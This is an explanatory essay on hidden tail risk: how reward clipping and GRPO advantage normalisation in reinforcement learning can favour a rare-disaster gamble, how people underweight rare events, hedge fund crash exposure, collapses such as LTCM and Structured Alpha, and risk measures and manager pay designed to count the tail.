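Some training methods cap large rewards and losses. DQN, a program that learned in 2015 to play Atari video games at superhuman levels, replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. This clipping let the same settings work for all the games, which have very different scoring scales. As Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, it also makes a reward of 1,000 indistinguishable from a reward of 1. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that clipping changes the program's objective and can lead to worse policies.

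If a developer clips losses at 10, the insurance seller's average becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = +0.89

Clipping losses at any limit below 99 makes the average reward positive. More data can't correct this, because taking the gamble is the best policy under the clipped rewards, and a program that sees thousands of disasters will still learn to take it.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has a similar effect. The model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a group of G answers, an advantage always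 lies between −√(G − 1) and √(G − 1), however extreme the reward. For 16 answers the limit is 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the same figure for the advantage of a single correct answer among 15 wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers a prompt 16 times, taking the insurance seller's gamble in eight answers and declining it, for a reward of 0, in the other eight. The total advantage of the eight gambling answers determines whether training makes the gamble more or less likely.

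| | Dividing by the standard deviation | Without dividing |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster (92.3% of groups) | +8.0 | +4.0 |
| One disaster (7.5% of groups) | −2.0 | −71.5 |
| Average over all groups | +7.2 | −2.0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes training favor the gamble, even though every reward is accurate and disasters occur at their true rate. A single loss of 150 makes the standard deviation so large that the division shrinks the loss's effect. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), leaves out the division. This is meant to stop very easy and very hard prompts from getting too much weight, but in this example it also steers training away from the gamble.

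Li and colleagues treat extreme rewards as scoring errors and propose limiting their influence further. This is sensible if a reward of −150 comes from a faulty scoring program but harmful if it comes from a real disaster, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Many language models are trained on pass-or-fail rewards, which don't reflect how much damage a failure does. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) analyzes GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. A program with a small bug and one that erases the user's files would both get 0. GRPO penalizes a failure more heavily when most other answers pass, but the penalty depends on how rare the failure is, not on how much damage it does.

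### Policies learned from limited data

A policy learned from data is risky partly because different data would have produced a different policy. In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) separate this risk from the risk of the action itself. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in a specified worst fraction of cases, and compare a learner with someone who knows the true probabilities. The learner's extra risk, or regret, has two parts. The post-sample regret is how much riskier the chosen action is than the best one, averaged over possible samples. The sample-risk premium is the additional risk that appears when the outcomes of the actions chosen across those samples are pooled.

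The premium can be positive even if every choice is optimal. In one of their examples, risk is the average of the worst half of losses. One action always loses 1. The other loses 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, so its worst half is an even mix of 2s and 0s, which also averages 1. A learner sees one past outcome of the second action, then takes the first action if that outcome was a loss of 2 and the second otherwise. Across many such learners, the loss is 2 in 3/16 of cases, 1 in 4/16 and 0 in 9/16. The worst half now averages 1.25, because losses of 1 have replaced most of its 0s. The post-sample regret is zero and the premium is 0.25.

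Besbes and Rieger then examined the standard method of choosing the action that would have had the lowest risk in the sample. The premium made up 74–97% of the regret in their numerical examples, so assessing only the chosen action could miss most of the regret.

The split is very different for the insurance seller. Suppose a firm uses this standard method to choose between e = 0 and e = 1 after 60 periods, measuring risk by the worst 5% of cases. The full gamble has an expected shortfall of 29.2, but it appears riskless in a clean sample, so the firm chooses it 54.7% of the time. The post-sample regret is about 16.0, and the premium is only about 0.4. Most of the problem is that the firm chose a bad action, and a tail-sensitive measure didn't help because the sample contained no tail losses.

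Averages can also hide a disaster that occurred in the sample. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to manage the risk of having sold a call option. The networks could trade the underlying asset once a day for 63 days, and occasional price jumps could cause large losses. Two networks differed only in how their training estimated the worst 0.1% of losses. Over 100,000 ordinary simulated price paths, both had an average error of −1.31 (positive errors are losses), yet their largest losses were 50.1 and 48.8.

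They then tested both networks on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%. The average loss was 17.5 for one network and 10.0 for the other, and the largest losses were 114 and 84. Only about 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should have been this extreme, so a difference of 7.5 on those paths would change the overall average by less than 0.01. Collecting 3,000 extreme paths took the equivalent of about 3 million ordinary ones. The result comes from one market model, and training on more paths, up to 400,000, did not clearly improve either network.

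Pérez Mendoza and Godin also limited how much the networks could borrow, because a network without a limit may start doubling its bets after losses. A program can learn that strategy simply by being trained to reduce its measured losses.

Averages can also hide rare gains. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette, 2026) gives extra weight to rare high rewards, which helps when a user can generate many answers and keep the best. When every action takes effect, the user can't discard the bad results.

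### How people learn about rare losses

People who learn from their own experience also tend to give rare events too little weight. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs. Everyone then made one choice for real money. Each student faced three of six problems.

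The problem closest to the insurance seller's situation offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, and the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the share choosing the option with the better average outcome differed between the groups by a mean of 36 percentage points.

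The students who clicked stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks across both buttons, and 78% had seen the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent clicks also mattered more, as the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of choices and the first half predicted 59%. This further reduces the influence of rare events, because they are seldom recent.

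Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error could account for the difference. The students may have weighed what they saw correctly but seen too few rare events. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. But sampling error alone can hide tail risk. Someone who tries the insurance seller's gamble seven times has a 93% chance of seeing only gains, and would then need unusual caution to turn the gamble down.

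A bad early result has the opposite effect. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, because a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. They showed that repeating successful actions biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people who overestimate an option keep trying it and discover their mistake, while those who underestimate it stop trying it and so don't find out they were wrong. The bias remains even if they try the option less often instead of stopping.

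Quitting after a disaster is the right decision for the insurance seller, though it would be a mistake in the profitable version with a loss of 50. In both cases, even this strong reaction to losses can make the business look safer than it is, because the only sellers left are those who haven't had a disaster. If 1,000 people start selling independently and each quits after their first loss, about 547 will remain after 60 periods. A newcomer who asks only current sellers will hear of no disasters.

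### Growth by survival

Investors give more money to managers with good records. Firms promote the traders with the best results, and junior colleagues copy them. Together, these choices increase the amount at stake when the disaster comes, even if nobody making them knows where the results came from.

Suppose trading desks exposed to a rare disaster start with 10% of a firm's capital. The firm gives more capital to successful desks, so the exposed desks' capital grows by 3% a month and the safe desks' by 1%. After 60 months without a disaster, the exposed desks have 26% of the capital, and after 100 they have 44%. If the same disaster then hits all the exposed desks, it will do far more damage than it would have done at the start.

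If disasters instead strike desks independently and each closes one desk, the exposed group loses 1% of its capital a month on average. It still grows faster than the safe group, and its share reaches about 16% after 60 months. Exposure spreads as long as the extra growth from clean records exceeds the rate at which disasters remove desks. The size of the loss doesn't affect whether exposure spreads if the rest of the firm, or the public, pays whatever a closed desk can't.

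Over a long enough period, selection may work against hidden tail exposure. *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk* (2017) simulated populations of decision-makers and found that learning from experience led to a weak preference for downside risk (the risk of poor results), while competition for survival led to strong avoidance of it. That is reassuring where disasters are frequent enough to remove exposed competitors before they grow, but many insurance sellers would keep clean records for longer than most managers stay in one job.

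## Hidden tail risk in real investment funds

If investors reward clean records, some funds that report steady profits should turn out to be selling insurance against crashes. Hedge funds are a natural place to look, but researchers usually have only the monthly returns that the funds choose to report, so they search those returns for signs that a fund is selling such insurance.

A fund's pattern of gains and losses can be a sign of hidden tail risk. Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, found that many types of hedge fund that trade shares had payoffs like those from selling puts on the stock market. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, matched the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indexes just by selling puts on a stock index. This doesn't prove that the funds sold puts, since other trades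 also lose money in a crash. A hedge fund index also can't show which funds carry the risk.

### Whether riskier funds earn more

Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, studied 6,252 hedge funds from 1994 to 2009. They estimated the tail risk in the economy each month from the worst daily falls of individual US shares, then checked how each fund did when that risk rose. The 20% of funds that did worst when tail risk rose earned about 6% a year more than the 20% that did best, after adjusting for other common risks.

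For each extra 1% that a fund lost in the 1998 crisis, it also lost an extra 0.56% on average in 2007–08. This is good evidence that a fund's exposure to crises lasts, though the comparison can only include funds that survived 1998.

Agarwal and colleagues used a different measure on 6,281 share-trading funds from 1996 to 2012. Over 24 months of returns, they counted how many of a fund's two worst months were also among the stock market's two worst. A fund scores 0, 0.5 or 1 for matching none, one or both. They multiplied this score by the fund's average loss in its two worst months, divided by the market's average loss in its two worst. For example, the market's worst months in 2007–08 were September and October 2008. A fund that also had its worst results in those two months, but lost half as much as the market, would have a final score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

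The average score was 0.38, but half the scores were 0.12 or lower and at least a quarter were zero. Funds that scored zero went on to earn 0.49% a month above the safe interest rate. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the rest into five groups by exposure. The four less exposed groups earned between 0.40% and 0.61%, and the most exposed group earned 1.17%. After adjusting for seven common risks, the most exposed group beat the zero-scoring funds by 4.68% a year. Nearly all the extra return therefore went to the most exposed group.

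The samples in both studies include the crises of 1998 and 2008, so the high returns of exposed funds aren't merely the result of studying a period without disasters. But two crises are a small sample, and the second measure can also miss the risk in a fund with a clean record. A fund that sold deep out-of-the-money puts during two calm years could score zero.

Holdings provide a partial check because large US managers must report the shares and options they own every quarter. These reports leave out any puts a fund has sold. Agarwal and colleagues still found that firms with high scores owned more shares that do badly in crashes and generally held fewer protective puts. They also found that after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, tail risk rose more among funds that had used Lehman as their main broker than among other funds. Like AIG, these funds were exposed through their funding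 as well as their investments.

Some managers seem to have anticipated the crisis. The funds bought more puts before it began, and in October 2008 their measured tail risk was significantly lower than it would have been if they had kept the shares they held before the crisis.

In *Do Hedge Funds Exploit Rare Disaster Concerns?*, Gao, Gao and Song (2018) dispute the idea that high returns are payment for tail risk. They used the prices of out-of-the-money puts to build an index of how worried investors are about disasters. Funds whose returns moved most closely with this index beat the others by 0.96% a month, yet had less exposure to disasters. They attribute this to skilled managers who profit from fears that don't come true. Both accounts can be right, because the 4.68% gap remained when Agarwal and colleagues controlled for this index. Some funds may earn a premium for bearing the risk,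 while others are good at judging when protection is overpriced.

The studies also disagree about which funds take more tail risk. Jiang and Kelly found more exposure among funds that don't borrow, while Agarwal and colleagues found more among funds that do. Both found more in funds that make investors commit their money for longer. Jiang and Kelly's most exposed funds were also younger, and their managers tended not to have their own money at stake, as one would expect if some managers take tail risk to build a record quickly.

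### Fixed-income arbitrage before and after 2008

Duarte and colleagues simulated five fixed-income arbitrage strategies. The trades mostly had positive skew, but the strategies differed a great deal. The figures below for each strategy are for an equal mix of its versions, and the last column shows the return left after adjusting for market risk and deducting typical hedge fund fees.

| Strategy | Return a month above the safe rate | Worst month | Skew | Unexplained return a month, after fees |
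|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap spread: bet on the gap between bank and safer interest rates | 0.41% | −8.6% | −0.11 | −0.09% |
| Yield curve: trade mispriced interest rates of different maturities | 0.52% | −5.2% | +1.00 | +0.34% |
| Mortgage: buy mortgage bonds and hedge the interest-rate risk | 0.41% | −7.6% | +0.06 | +0.27% |
| Volatility: sell options on interest rates | 0.58% | −9.6% | −0.93 | +0.08% |
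| Capital structure: trade insurance on a company's debt against its shares | 0.71% | −2.0% | +2.56 | +0.68% |

Selling volatility fits the pattern of steady gains and rare large losses, and its average return was higher than that of three of the other four strategies. Yield curve trading does not fit the pattern, and it was the only single strategy with a statistically significant unexplained return after fees. A mix of the yield curve, mortgage and capital structure strategies also had a significant unexplained return, of 0.28% a month. These three strategies need complex models, so the extra return may be a reward for expertise.

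The remaining return could also be compensation for the risk of a disaster that hadn't happened yet. Duarte and colleagues argue against this because they had adjusted for the returns on bank shares and corporate bonds, which would suffer in the same disaster and should already include that compensation. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the strategies would move with those assets in a disaster much as they do in ordinary months. The capital structure data also cover only four years, 2001 to 2004.

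Real funds did much worse once the data included 2008. *Hedge Fund Tail Risk* (Adrian, Brunnermeier and Nguyen, 2013) reports that an index of fixed-income arbitrage funds earned only 0.11% a month above the safe rate from 1994 to 2009, with a skew of −4.00. Its worst month was a loss of 14.1%, about eight standard deviations below its average. No single version in the simulations had a month even four standard deviations below its average. The comparison isn't exact, because real funds combine strategies and vary their borrowing, but the image of steady earnings until a rare catastrophe seems to fit the funds better than it fits most of the trades.

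Forced selling may explain part of the difference. When funds that have borrowed heavily lose money, lenders demand more collateral, so the funds sell, and prices fall further for everyone holding the same assets. Adrian and colleagues found that different styles of hedge fund moved together about 45% more strongly in bad months than in typical ones, and for fixed-income arbitrage the increase was 166%. The overall hedge fund index looked less alarming, with a skew of −0.27 compared with −0.86 for the stock market.

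### Four collapses

Lists of famous collapses make collapses seem more common than they are. If only one fund in 1,000 collapsed each year, an industry of 6,000 funds would still have about 60 collapses in a decade, enough for a long list. In *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability*, Alquist and Lewis (2025) reviewed several episodes of distress and concluded that the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an isolated case. Alquist works for the Managed Funds Association, which represents the industry, and the paper covers danger to the financial system, not losses to a fund's own investors. Individual cases can still show what investors knew before the loss.

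Victor Niederhoffer's funds had returned around 30% a year since the early 1980s. In 1997 he lost heavily in Thailand when its currency collapsed. Then, on October 27, the S&P 500 fell 6.9%. It rose 5.1% the next day, but the puts he had sold had wiped out the funds, which lost roughly $130 million.

This was a misjudgment, not a fraud. Investors could have known that he sold options and that he had just taken a large loss, which is when a trader is most tempted to raise the stakes. But knowing about a trader's risks did not necessarily protect investors. He opened another fund, Matador, in 2002, which made large gains before losing about three-quarters of its value in 2007. By then his first collapse had been public for ten years.

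**Long-Term Capital Management, 1998.** LTCM used borrowed money for fixed-income arbitrage and similar trades. It gained about 20% after fees in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors but kept most of its positions. This raised its leverage to more than 25 to 1, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

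The fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost more than 90% of its capital in 1998, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). An investor who put in $100 at the start and left it there would have had about $280 at the end of 1997 and less than $28 nine months later. The Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to put in new money because it feared that a rapid sale of LTCM's positions would disrupt markets around the world.

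Duarte and colleagues cite Roger Lowenstein's estimates that LTCM lost $1.6 billion on swap spreads and more than $1.3 billion on volatility. These are the two strategies in the table with negative skew, and neither had a significant return left after adjustment for market risk, even before fees.

The partners of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had most of their own wealth in the fund, which is strong evidence that they believed in it. Rahl's *Value-at-Risk* describes how they built the portfolio to get the highest return for the least variance, relying on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. Jorion's *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (2000) concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on recent history and concentrated its bets. Outsiders had little chance to correct the mistake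 because LTCM kept its positions secret even from its investors, and each bank that lent to it saw mainly its own trades with the fund. But outsiders could have asked how much LTCM was borrowing in total. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), named excessive leverage as the main policy issue.

**Short-volatility products, February 2018.** The best-known short-volatility product was XIV, a note that Credit Suisse issued from 2010. The VIX measures the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500, and XIV paid the opposite of each day's return on VIX futures. Buyers of those futures usually pay more than the protection turns out to be worth, so betting against the futures tends to be profitable. XIV had some bad stretches, including a fall of more than half in 2011, but it gained about 187%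 in 2017.

On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell 4.1%. The VIX futures that XIV tracked inversely rose about 96%, so the note lost about 96% of its value in a day, and Credit Suisse closed it. Such products had to buy futures as the price rose, to keep their exposure in line with their shrinking value, and this buying pushed the price up further.

Anyone could have worked out the risk, since a product that pays the opposite of an asset's daily return loses everything if the asset's price doubles in a day. The issuer also warned in the prospectus that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero". The risk was harder to see in the price history of VIX futures, which began only in 2004 and included nothing like the crash of October 1987.

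The LJM Preservation and Growth Fund, which sold options on S&P 500 futures, lost about 80% in two days that same week. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the fund's managers in 2021, alleging that they had misled investors about the risk.

Structured Alpha was a group of funds that the insurer Allianz ran for pension funds and other institutions in the United States. The funds sold options, mainly on the S&P 500, and were supposed to spend part of the income on puts to limit losses in a crash. They began in 2005 and held more than $11 billion by the end of 2019. When the pandemic hit markets in February and March 2020, investors lost more than $5 billion.

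Allianz's US fund business pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2022, and the company agreed to pay about $6 billion, most of it to investors. The lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, pleaded guilty in 2024. The managers had told clients that the funds' protective puts would start to pay after a market fall of 10% to 25%, but they had bought cheaper puts that paid only after a much larger fall.

Clients knew that the funds sold options, and many asked how much the funds would lose in a crash. The managers altered the answers. According to the SEC, one risk report originally showed a loss of about 42.15% in a market crash, and the managers deleted the 2 before sending it, so clients saw a loss of about 4.15%.

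## Performance measures and pay rules that try to count the tail

Structured Alpha's clients asked how much the funds would lose in a crash, which average returns and Sharpe ratios don't show. The standard single-number measures of such a loss are value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (also called CVaR). At the 95% level, VaR is the cutoff that losses should exceed only 5% of the time, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

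The insurance seller loses money only 1% of the time, so its 95% VaR is a gain of 1. Even its 99% VaR is a gain of 1. For expected shortfall, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 1% with a loss of 150 and another 4% with a gain of 1:

(0.01 × 150 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 29.2

For the profitable seller, whose rare loss is 50, the same calculation gives an expected shortfall of 9.2, but the VaR is still a gain of 1. The size of the disaster changes expected shortfall but does not affect VaR until the disaster is frequent enough to cross the cutoff.

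VaR can also make spreading a risk look dangerous. A firm that takes six times the insurance seller's gamble can lose 900, yet its 95% VaR is a gain of 6. If it splits that exposure among six independent gambles, the chance of at least one disaster is 5.9%, just over the 5% cutoff, and the VaR becomes a loss of 145. Expected shortfall correctly falls with the split, from 175 to about 149.

All these figures use the true probabilities. An analyst with only 60 periods of results would estimate the expected shortfall from the worst three. If the record contains no disaster, those are all gains of 1, so both measures show a gain. If it contains one disaster, the estimate is a loss of (150 − 1 − 1)/3, or 49.3. No record of this length produces an estimate close to the true 29.2.

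### What a VaR limit does to behavior

Banks and funds often use VaR to limit risk as well as to describe it. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor would best respond to such a limit. Their investor can buy or sell protection against every possible state of the market, and must keep the probability of ending below a set floor under a stated level. She buys protection against moderately bad states but not the worst ones, because protection against the worst states costs the most and the limit allows her to leave them uncovered.

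In an invented example, an investor starts with $100, values every doubling of her wealth equally, and can earn no interest. One limit requires at least a 95% chance of ending with $90 or more. The other, the kind Basak and Shapiro recommend, caps expected losses by requiring that insurance against any shortfall below $90 would cost no more than $2.

| State | Probability | Price today of $1 in that state | Final wealth, no limit | With the VaR limit | With the cap on expected losses |
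|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | $0.68 | $117.6 | $112.3 | $107.6 |
| Poor | 16% | $0.22 | $72.7 | $90.0 | $90.0 |
| Crash | 4% | $0.10 | $40.0 | $38.2 | $70.0 |

To meet the VaR limit, she raises her wealth in the poor state by accepting less in the other two. She therefore loses more in a crash than she would without the limit. The cap on expected losses includes every dollar of shortfall, so she has to insure against part of the crash.

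In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, a VaR limit made losses in the worst states 1–10% larger than they were with no limit. Those losses were often two to ten times as large as under a cap on expected losses, mostly because the cap reduces them, and the size of the gap depends on how tight the cap is. The main fault of a VaR limit in these calculations is that it barely changes the worst losses.

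It may do more harm while markets are falling. An investor who is close to missing her floor buys more shares than an unrestricted investor would, because a rebound could still lift her above it. In a market with many such investors, this makes share prices more volatile during declines. The model assumes that she knows the true probabilities and that prices never jump, so real investors would probably respond less precisely. Belhaj, Bourlès and Deroïan (2025) modeled financial institutions that own shares in one another and manage risk by VaR. Closer links between the institutions in this model lead to more risk-taking and a higher expected shortfall.

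### A score that is hard to game

Ingersoll and colleagues looked for a performance measure that a manager could raise only by having real skill or information. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists their four conditions:

1. The measure gives each fund a single score, so that investors can rank funds.
2. The score depends on percentage returns and not on the size of the fund.
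3. A manager without special information can't raise his expected score by departing from the benchmark, but a manager with such information can.
4. The measure is consistent with the standard theory of how markets set prices.

The measure that meets these conditions is

Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δt] × ln{average of [(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ)}

Here r is the fund's return in each period, r_f is the safe return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ is the investor's risk aversion, usually between 2 and 4. Θ is the steady yearly return above the safe rate that the investor would value as much as the fund's actual returns.

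The formula is concave, so a large loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it. Borrowing more or adding risks that pay nothing therefore doesn't help. The formula also treats each period separately. A manager who has a lucky January can raise his Sharpe ratio by holding cash for the rest of the year, but this doesn't improve his expected Θ.

Suppose the insurance seller starts each period with capital of 200, so it gains 0.5% or loses 75%. With ρ at 3, a safe rate of zero and one period as the unit of time, the average inside the formula is

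0.99 × 1.005^(−2) + 0.01 × 0.25^(−2) = 0.98 + 0.16 = 1.14

The logarithm of 1.14 is 0.131, and dividing by −2 gives a score of −6.6% per period. The profitable seller, which loses 25% in a disaster, scores +0.1%. So with the true probabilities, the measure distinguishes the two sellers. The size of the score depends heavily on ρ. The first seller scores −2.5% if ρ is 2 and −16% if ρ is 4.

In practice, however, Ingersoll and colleagues calculate the score from past returns. Both sellers score +0.5% on a record without disasters. The third condition is about the expected score, which is the average over every record a manager might produce, including those with disasters. The insurance seller's gamble lowers that average but raises the actual score in 54.7% of 60-period records.

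Researchers can use the same idea to look for suspiciously good records. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio", roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus 1. It estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to find a fund's risk unattractive. In a sample of 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios significantly above 150, and other tests for manipulated returns flagged 27 of those. If the insurance seller's premiums had a standard deviation of 0.1% of its capital, its clean record would have a doubt ratio of about 10,000. But an honest business with equally steady returns would have the same ratio, so a high ratio justifies inspecting a fund but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

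### Training on the worst results

Developers can also train a program to account for the tail. Ordinary reinforcement learning minimizes the program's average cost, while CVaR reinforcement learning minimizes its average cost in the worst cases. The simplest version runs the program many times and averages the worst results. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) explains that this method becomes unreliable far into the tail. With 2,000 runs, for example, an estimate for the worst 0.2% averages only four results.

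Their method uses many more of the results. It picks a fairly high threshold, u, and fits a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The curve has a scale, σ, and a shape, ξ, which is larger for heavier tails. The method then extrapolates to the rarer losses:

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

The number s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share in the target tail. Suppose 200 of 2,000 losses are above a threshold of 10, σ is 5 and the shape ξ is 0.4. For the worst 0.2% of losses, s is 0.1/0.002 = 50, and the estimated average loss is about 97. If ξ were 0.6, the estimate would be about 220, so a modest error in ξ can more than double the estimate.

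Davar and colleagues first tried the method on problems with a known best policy, and it approached that policy faster than simple averaging did, especially when the tails were heavy. However, the losses in these problems followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which is the ideal case for the method. They then trained a program to choose how much of one risk to hedge after selling an option. The method had much smaller errors than simple averaging, most clearly when each training step used only 1,000 simulated paths. Neither method converged to the correct answer, because both estimates are biased in samples of limited size.

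The original method had to re-estimate the risk separately for every adjustable number in the policy, which limited it to very simple policies. Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed this limit in October 2026 by computing the whole gradient at once, so the method can now train neural networks. They compared two option-hedging networks, and the one trained this way had a smaller average loss on extreme paths, 10.0 compared with 17.5. The loss exceeded on only 5% of those paths was also smaller, 35.5 compared with 49.2.

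The new network also improved faster in about the first 15 rounds of training, and its results varied less between runs. After about 20 rounds, the two methods had similar validation scores. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the gain on extreme paths does not mean overall risk falls by as much.

Both networks had many disasters to learn from, because price jumps occur in about 2.5% of paths in this simulated market. Even the smallest training set, of 50,000 paths, should contain more than 1,200 paths with a jump. A clean record from the insurance seller contains no disasters for the method to learn from. If the premiums follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, extrapolating from the lowest ones suggests that the worst 0.1% of periods bring an average gain of about 0.3, when they actually bring an average loss of 150.

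### Four changes to managers' pay

If a fund loses everything, its Θ score is minus infinity for any ρ above 1, but its manager's pay can't fall below what he has agreed to put at risk. This difference helps explain why Foster and Young find that managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior returns, while some performance measures can't be gamed. They tested four common reforms against their mimic, an unskilled manager who sells options to copy a skilled manager's returns. In their example, the mimic beats a bond by 10% a year and has a 38.6% chance of lasting ten years.

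**High-water marks.** Under this rule, a manager earns a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak. This stops managers from collecting bonuses for recovering earlier losses. But the mimic's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses, so the rule never reduces his bonuses.

**Postponed bonuses.** Suppose the mimic starts with $100 million, collects the 2% management fee each year, and gets his 20% bonus only at the end of the tenth year. If the fund survives, his bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young give this figure as the expected bonus, but it must first be multiplied by the 38.6% chance of survival, which gives about $16.7 million. With about $24 million in expected management fees, his expected total is about $41 million. That is only slightly less than the $42 million he could expect with yearly bonuses, before allowing for the delay. Waiting costs him little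 because his faked gains compound, which offsets the growing chance that the fund will have collapsed.

**Equity stakes.** Investors may require a manager to keep some of his own money in the fund, but he might offset this stake with private trades. Even if he can't, the mimic's strategy earns the same as the bond on average, so his stake has the same expected value as if he had bought the bond. The requirement would deter a mimic who is afraid of losing his savings, unless he can spread them over several funds with unrelated risks. It does little to stop a manager who sincerely misjudges the danger. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management misjudged it while most of their own wealth was in the fund.

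**Penalties.** A manager could deposit money that he forfeits if the fund does badly. Foster and Young consider this the best of the four in theory, but it deters skilled managers too. Let δ be the deposit, F the fee for a successful record, and X the factor by which that record beats the bond over the whole period. All amounts are relative to what the bond would have earned.

1. A skilled manager could invest the deposit herself and gain δ(X − 1). She will run the fund only if F is larger than δ(X − 1).
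2. The mimic earns F with probability 1/X and loses δ with probability 1 − 1/X. He will run the fund only if F/X is larger than δ(1 − 1/X).
3. Multiplying both sides of the mimic's condition by X gives F > δ(X − 1), which is the same as the skilled manager's condition.

In the ten-year example, X is 2.59. If the fee for success is $40 million, a deposit of about $25 million is just enough to deter the mimic. But a skilled manager could make a $40 million profit by investing that $25 million herself, so she has no reason to open the fund either. If she is allowed to invest the deposit in the fund, she loses nothing by making it, but the mimic can then do the same. The deposit becomes another equity stake, which doesn't deter him.

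This result depends on two assumptions. The mimic cares only about his average earnings, and the skilled manager has $25 million that she could invest as well as she invests the fund. A smaller deposit would deter a mimic who fears ruin, and many skilled managers might accept it. Penalties may therefore screen out some mimics in practice.

Some funds already charge "fulcrum" fees, which *Carrot and Stick* describes as giving the manager a share of any return above a benchmark and deducting the same share of any shortfall. If a $100 million fund lost everything and the benchmark had not fallen, a 20% share would mean a deduction of at least $20 million. That deters a mimic only if he has the money and the contract is enforceable.

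### Pay that waits for the evidence

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about pay. In their model, a manager and her investors gradually learn from her returns how skilled she is, and investors move their money accordingly. She can also secretly make fairly priced bets with any pattern of payoffs to improve her reputation temporarily. In a simplified version of the model, she sells disaster insurance and adds noise to the premium so that investors can't recognize the trade. Enough noise would also lower the fund's doubt ratio.

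The temptation to gamble is strongest for an impatient manager whose skill would work equally well in a much larger fund, because a better reputation then brings in a lot of money quickly. It is also stronger when skilled managers earn high returns for the risk they take, since good results then change investors' beliefs more. Managers who seemed promising but then had disappointing returns are especially likely to gamble. High-water marks prevent this if investors don't add or withdraw money in response to the fund's results, but generally fail when they do.

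In other models, the prospect of future fees can make a manager careful. Lan, Wang and Yang, in *The economics of hedge funds*, describe a skilled manager who borrows less after poor results to keep the fund from closing. But a fund with a hidden tail risk may collapse with no earlier poor results to warn its manager.

Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract whose payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. A gamble can mislead investors only temporarily, so the contract delays payment while they learn her true skill. The promised amount is always at least what she could earn elsewhere, which keeps her from leaving or renegotiating. In the model, this completely removes the incentive to gamble.

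They point out that the contract resembles proposals to defer bankers' bonuses and let banks reduce them later (a "clawback") if the profits turn out to be false. The proposals address a real problem. After its losses on subprime mortgages, the Swiss bank UBS told shareholders in 2008 that its pay system had not properly distinguished skill from profits that came from cheap funding. But the model gives a theoretical reason for deferral and does not test it at banks. *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2016) provides some evidence from mutual funds. Managers with explicit performance pay had better results afterward, especially when their pay depended on performance over a longer period. However, better-run firms may be more likely to choose such contracts, and later returns can also contain hidden tail risk.

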